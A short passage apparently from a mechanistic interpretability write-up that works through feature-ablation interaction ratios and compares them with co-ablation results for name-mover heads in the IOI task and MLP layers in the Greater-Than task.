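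The fall from 0.74 to 0.59 also does not show that interactions become stronger in larger sets. Suppose removing any one of three features alone causes a loss of 1, and removing any pair causes a joint loss of 1.48, a ratio of 0.74. Each pairwise interaction then reduces the joint loss by 0.52. Without a three-way interaction, removing all three would cause a loss of 3 − 3 × 0.52 = 1.44, a ratio of 0.48. The observed ratio of 0.59 implies a loss of 1.77, so in this simplified case a three-way interaction of 0.33 partly offsets the pairwise ones.

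Language models don't necessarily follow the same pattern. Kendiukhov tested one model and only eight triplets, selected for their related functions and spread over several layers. Parallel heads can behave in the opposite way. In the IOI results from *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing them separately did in total. For the two MLP layers that partly duplicate each other in the Greater-Than task, the ratio was about 1.2.
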